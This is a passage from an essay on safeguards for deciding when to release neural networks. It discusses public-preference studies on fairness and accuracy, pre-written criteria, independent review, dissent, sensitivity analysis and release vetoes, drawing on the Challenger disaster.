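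The result suggests that a team's choice of network may depend on which measurements the team is shown. But the sample was small, the platform was imaginary, and everyone saw the accuracy figures first. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to respond to the fairness results. We can't tell from this study how the same people would choose if they had a deadline and a product to sell.

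Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 members of the US public about automated decisions in hiring, mortgages, medical insurance and prison sentencing. The options in one question ranged from a system that strongly favoured one group but was otherwise correct to a system that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. After a pilot, the researchers removed the neutral option so that people had to choose.

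Participants' preferences varied with the situation, which is evidence against using the same trade-off for every application. Many also regarded unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy, so an engineer who plots fairness and accuracy on separate axes may be measuring something different from what the people affected care about. But the participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so the study doesn't show how engineers choose.

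### Testing the remedies

Engineers often recommend five safeguards for release decisions: writing the criteria before seeing results, getting an independent review, recording dissent, running a sensitivity analysis, and giving someone the authority to refuse release. Some have statistical or experimental support, but none has strong evidence from controlled trials on real release decisions.

**Writing criteria in advance** is the best-supported way to improve judgement. As shown earlier, choosing the best of several test results makes a network look safer than it is, and choosing a limit to suit the results has a similar effect. This happened with the shuttle's turbine blades. But a written limit is little use if the person under pressure to meet it can also waive it, as the booster project manager did. The criteria therefore need to state who may grant an exception and who must be told.

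The shuttle's software is the best example of **independent review**. Feynman found that a separate group tested the programs as if it were a sceptical customer. The developers took any error it found very seriously, and it had found only about six. He saw none of the gradual loosening of standards that he had found in the engines and boosters, but managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because so few problems turned up. This is one case with no comparison group, and software with a clear specification may be easier to check than a neural network.

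**Recording dissent** might have changed the Challenger decision. At the end of the teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already stopped arguing because he felt that no one was listening. The launch director later said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, although that is easier to say after an accident. According to Rae and Alexander, groups tend to settle on the majority view when nobody can demonstrate the right answer, so they need a procedure that brings out minority views. The people deciding can still dismiss a doubt after hearing it, as the GPT-4o release showed.

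**Sensitivity analysis** means changing the assumptions to see whether the decision changes. NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the O-rings because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. But they predicted erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data, and some points were twice as high as the fitted curve. If the erosion doubled, it would reach two thirds of the failure depth. A further 50% increase, perhaps from a stronger jet of gas, would bring it to the full failure depth. This arithmetic can be checked without a trial, but sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary, and this example leaves out the effect of cold.

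The case for giving someone **authority to refuse release** rests mostly on experience. Thiokol effectively had that authority, because Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against its advice, but its managers also had a major customer to please. A veto is therefore more likely to work if the person holding it doesn't lose money or status when a release is late. That person may refuse too often, since they would be blamed for an accident but not for the benefits people missed, so someone should review refusals as well.

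### When the situation is new

Rules can fail in situations that their authors didn't foresee. NASA's written temperature limit for launches was 31°F, not 53°F. The air had warmed to 36°F by the time Challenger took off, so the launch met the rule. The engineers who wanted to stop it were relying on judgement.

Feakins and colleagues similarly object to turning safety arguments for advanced AI into fixed standards, because developers could then no longer fit the argument to a particular system and its use.

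One reply is that engineers can set a rule for situations where nobody knows what will happen. Thiokol's engineers couldn't predict how the seals would behave at 26°F, but they could recommend launching only within the temperature range of earlier flights. A team can write a similar rule for a network, such as not using it in fog until someone has tested it there. The team can then tighten the requirements at any time on judgement alone, but needs new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the project to relax them.

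This works when waiting is safe, as it would have been for Challenger. It is harder to defend when the existing system is also dangerous, because each month of delay leaves people exposed to the old risk. The team then needs to compare the two risks, and "not yet proven safe" isn't a sufficient reason to keep the old system. A rule against leaving familiar conditions could also prevent a team from learning about new ones, unless the team runs tests that don't put people at risk. Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how the O-rings sprang back into shape, and they still didn't have enough when NASA's managers asked for proof.
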